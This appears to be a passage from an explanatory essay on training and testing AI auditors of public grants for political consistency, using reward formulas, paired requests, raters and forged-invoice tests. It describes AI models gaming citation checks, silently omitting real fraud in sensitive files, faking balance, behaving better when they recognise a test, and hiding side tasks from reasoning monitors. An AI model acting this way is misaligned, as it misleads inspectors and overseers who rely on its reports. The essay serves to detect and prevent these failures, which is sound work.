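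The second remedy was to rewrite the rule, much as a government agency clarifies a vague law. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged a set of conversations under each wording using all 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all 12 judgements match, about 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. They also trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a higher reward for better results:

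reward = (1 − β)(1 − average disagreement) + β(1 − size of the edit)

The second term discourages the model from changing the rule too much, and β sets how strongly. One rule originally required a response to "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, and rights of association". A rewritten version required it not to "infringe upon" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096. Most of the seven people who compared the rewritten rules with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, although not infringing on someone's privacy is arguably a smaller duty than respecting it.

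An agency could use this method on the rule "flag grants that waste public money". The rewriting model might produce "flag a payment if the file shows that the goods never arrived". It might also produce "flag any grant whose description contains the word diversity", which every model would apply the same way. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended. The people responsible for the programme would have to approve the new wording, and the law-change test and the closed cases would show whether it leads to correct findings.

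### Consistency, raters and criteria

Three other methods seem promising for AI auditors, although they are proposals here and not established results.

A developer could train the model on pairs of requests that differ only in the requester's politics, and reward it for giving both requesters the same correct findings. If *a* is the average share of items the model classifies correctly and *d* is the share it classifies differently for the two requesters, a simple reward would be

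reward = *a* − λ*d*

where λ sets the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose a file has 100 items, of which 60 are sound and 40 have problems. One model classifies 90 correctly for A and 70 for B, with 20 items changing category. Another calls everything sound for both requesters, so it is right about 60 items and never inconsistent. With λ at 0.5, the first model earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the second earns 0.6. With λ at 2, the first earns only 0.4, and training would favour the model that finds nothing. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to discourage bias without making silence the best policy. The training data should also include pairs in which the law changes, with a reward for changing the finding.

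Raters with different politics could help with wording by judging, for example, whether "policy disagreement" describes a grant fairly or whether the summary of an aide's objection is mocking. The developer could reward each answer according to the lower of the scores from progressive and conservative raters, and should not simply average them. Suppose one answer gets 0.9 from progressives and 0.5 from conservatives, and another gets 0.7 and 0.65. The first has the higher average, but this method would favour the second because its lower score is 0.65 rather than 0.5.

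Approval is a poor test of factual flags, such as a claim that the sign maker received two payments. To judge those, raters need the bank record and a yes-or-no question. Even then they will not always agree. In a similar comparison of paired answers, Anthropic's human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

The third method is to reward the model for naming the criterion behind each flag. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but a model can easily game this check by attaching a statute to a flag it would have raised anyway. To test whether the citation affected the flag, the developer can delete the cited clause and run the file again. If the model still reports that the gun club's grant breaks the statute, the clause made no difference and the citation should earn no reward.

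### False balance and missed fraud

A developer who rewards even-handedness may get a model that flags both sides' programmes equally often, whatever their records contain. Suppose a diversity programme has made 12 duplicate payments and a shooting programme has made three. An honest auditor would report all of them, and someone will accuse it of bias because the counts differ. A model that had learned to keep the counts equal might leave out some of the 12 or look for weak cases against the shooting programme. To prevent this, the training set should include many files in which one programme has worse faults than the other. The left-coded programme should be worse in half of these files and the right-coded one in the rest.

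Grader models can make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A model trained with such a grader could earn a high reward for bland summaries such as "Views differ on this payment", which would not help an inspector who has found two payments with the same invoice number.

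A model may also learn that politically sensitive files are risky and stop reporting real fraud in them. Outright refusals appear to be rare in at least some recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, refused none of the legitimate but sensitive requests in one test without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them in the company's own app. But a model can also accept the task and return a report that looks complete but leaves out a fraud, and the requester will probably never know.

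The developer can test whether political sensitivity affects the model by planting the same forged invoices in dull and sensitive programmes. If the model finds 90 out of 100 in road repairs but only 70 out of 100 in tribal history grants, it is holding back on the grants. It might also do the opposite and flag too many invoices in programmes linked to scandal in its training data. In either case, the reward should penalise missed forgeries heavily enough that staying silent about a sensitive programme is never the safest choice.

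### Behaving well only when tested

A model that recognises the test may behave better than it does in real audits. This is a particular risk with the requester swap, because 500 invented files with one changed sentence don't look much like an agency's normal workload. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. In an update to the card, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings.

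Reading the model's reasoning may sometimes help to detect political bias. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An agency therefore can't assume that the reasoning would reveal political bias, though the finding doesn't show that the model hides any.

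Testing the model on real work is safer. When an aide submits a file, the agency can also run a copy with the aide's politics reversed, compare the flags and send the aide only the answer to the original. The copy should have the same access limits as the original, and the agency should keep it out of the official record so that nobody acts on it by mistake. If the flip rate is 3% on the invented files and 11% on real ones, the 3% figure is probably too optimistic. But real files are also messier, so the agency needs to repeat some real requests unchanged before it blames the requester's politics.

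OpenAI has applied its bias test to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those conversations have nothing to do with politics. If only 1% of the responses were political, up to 1% of those could show bias and the overall rate would still be that low. An agency should therefore report its flip rate for contested grants only, because including thousands of uncontroversial payments, such as electricity bills, would make almost any model look fair.
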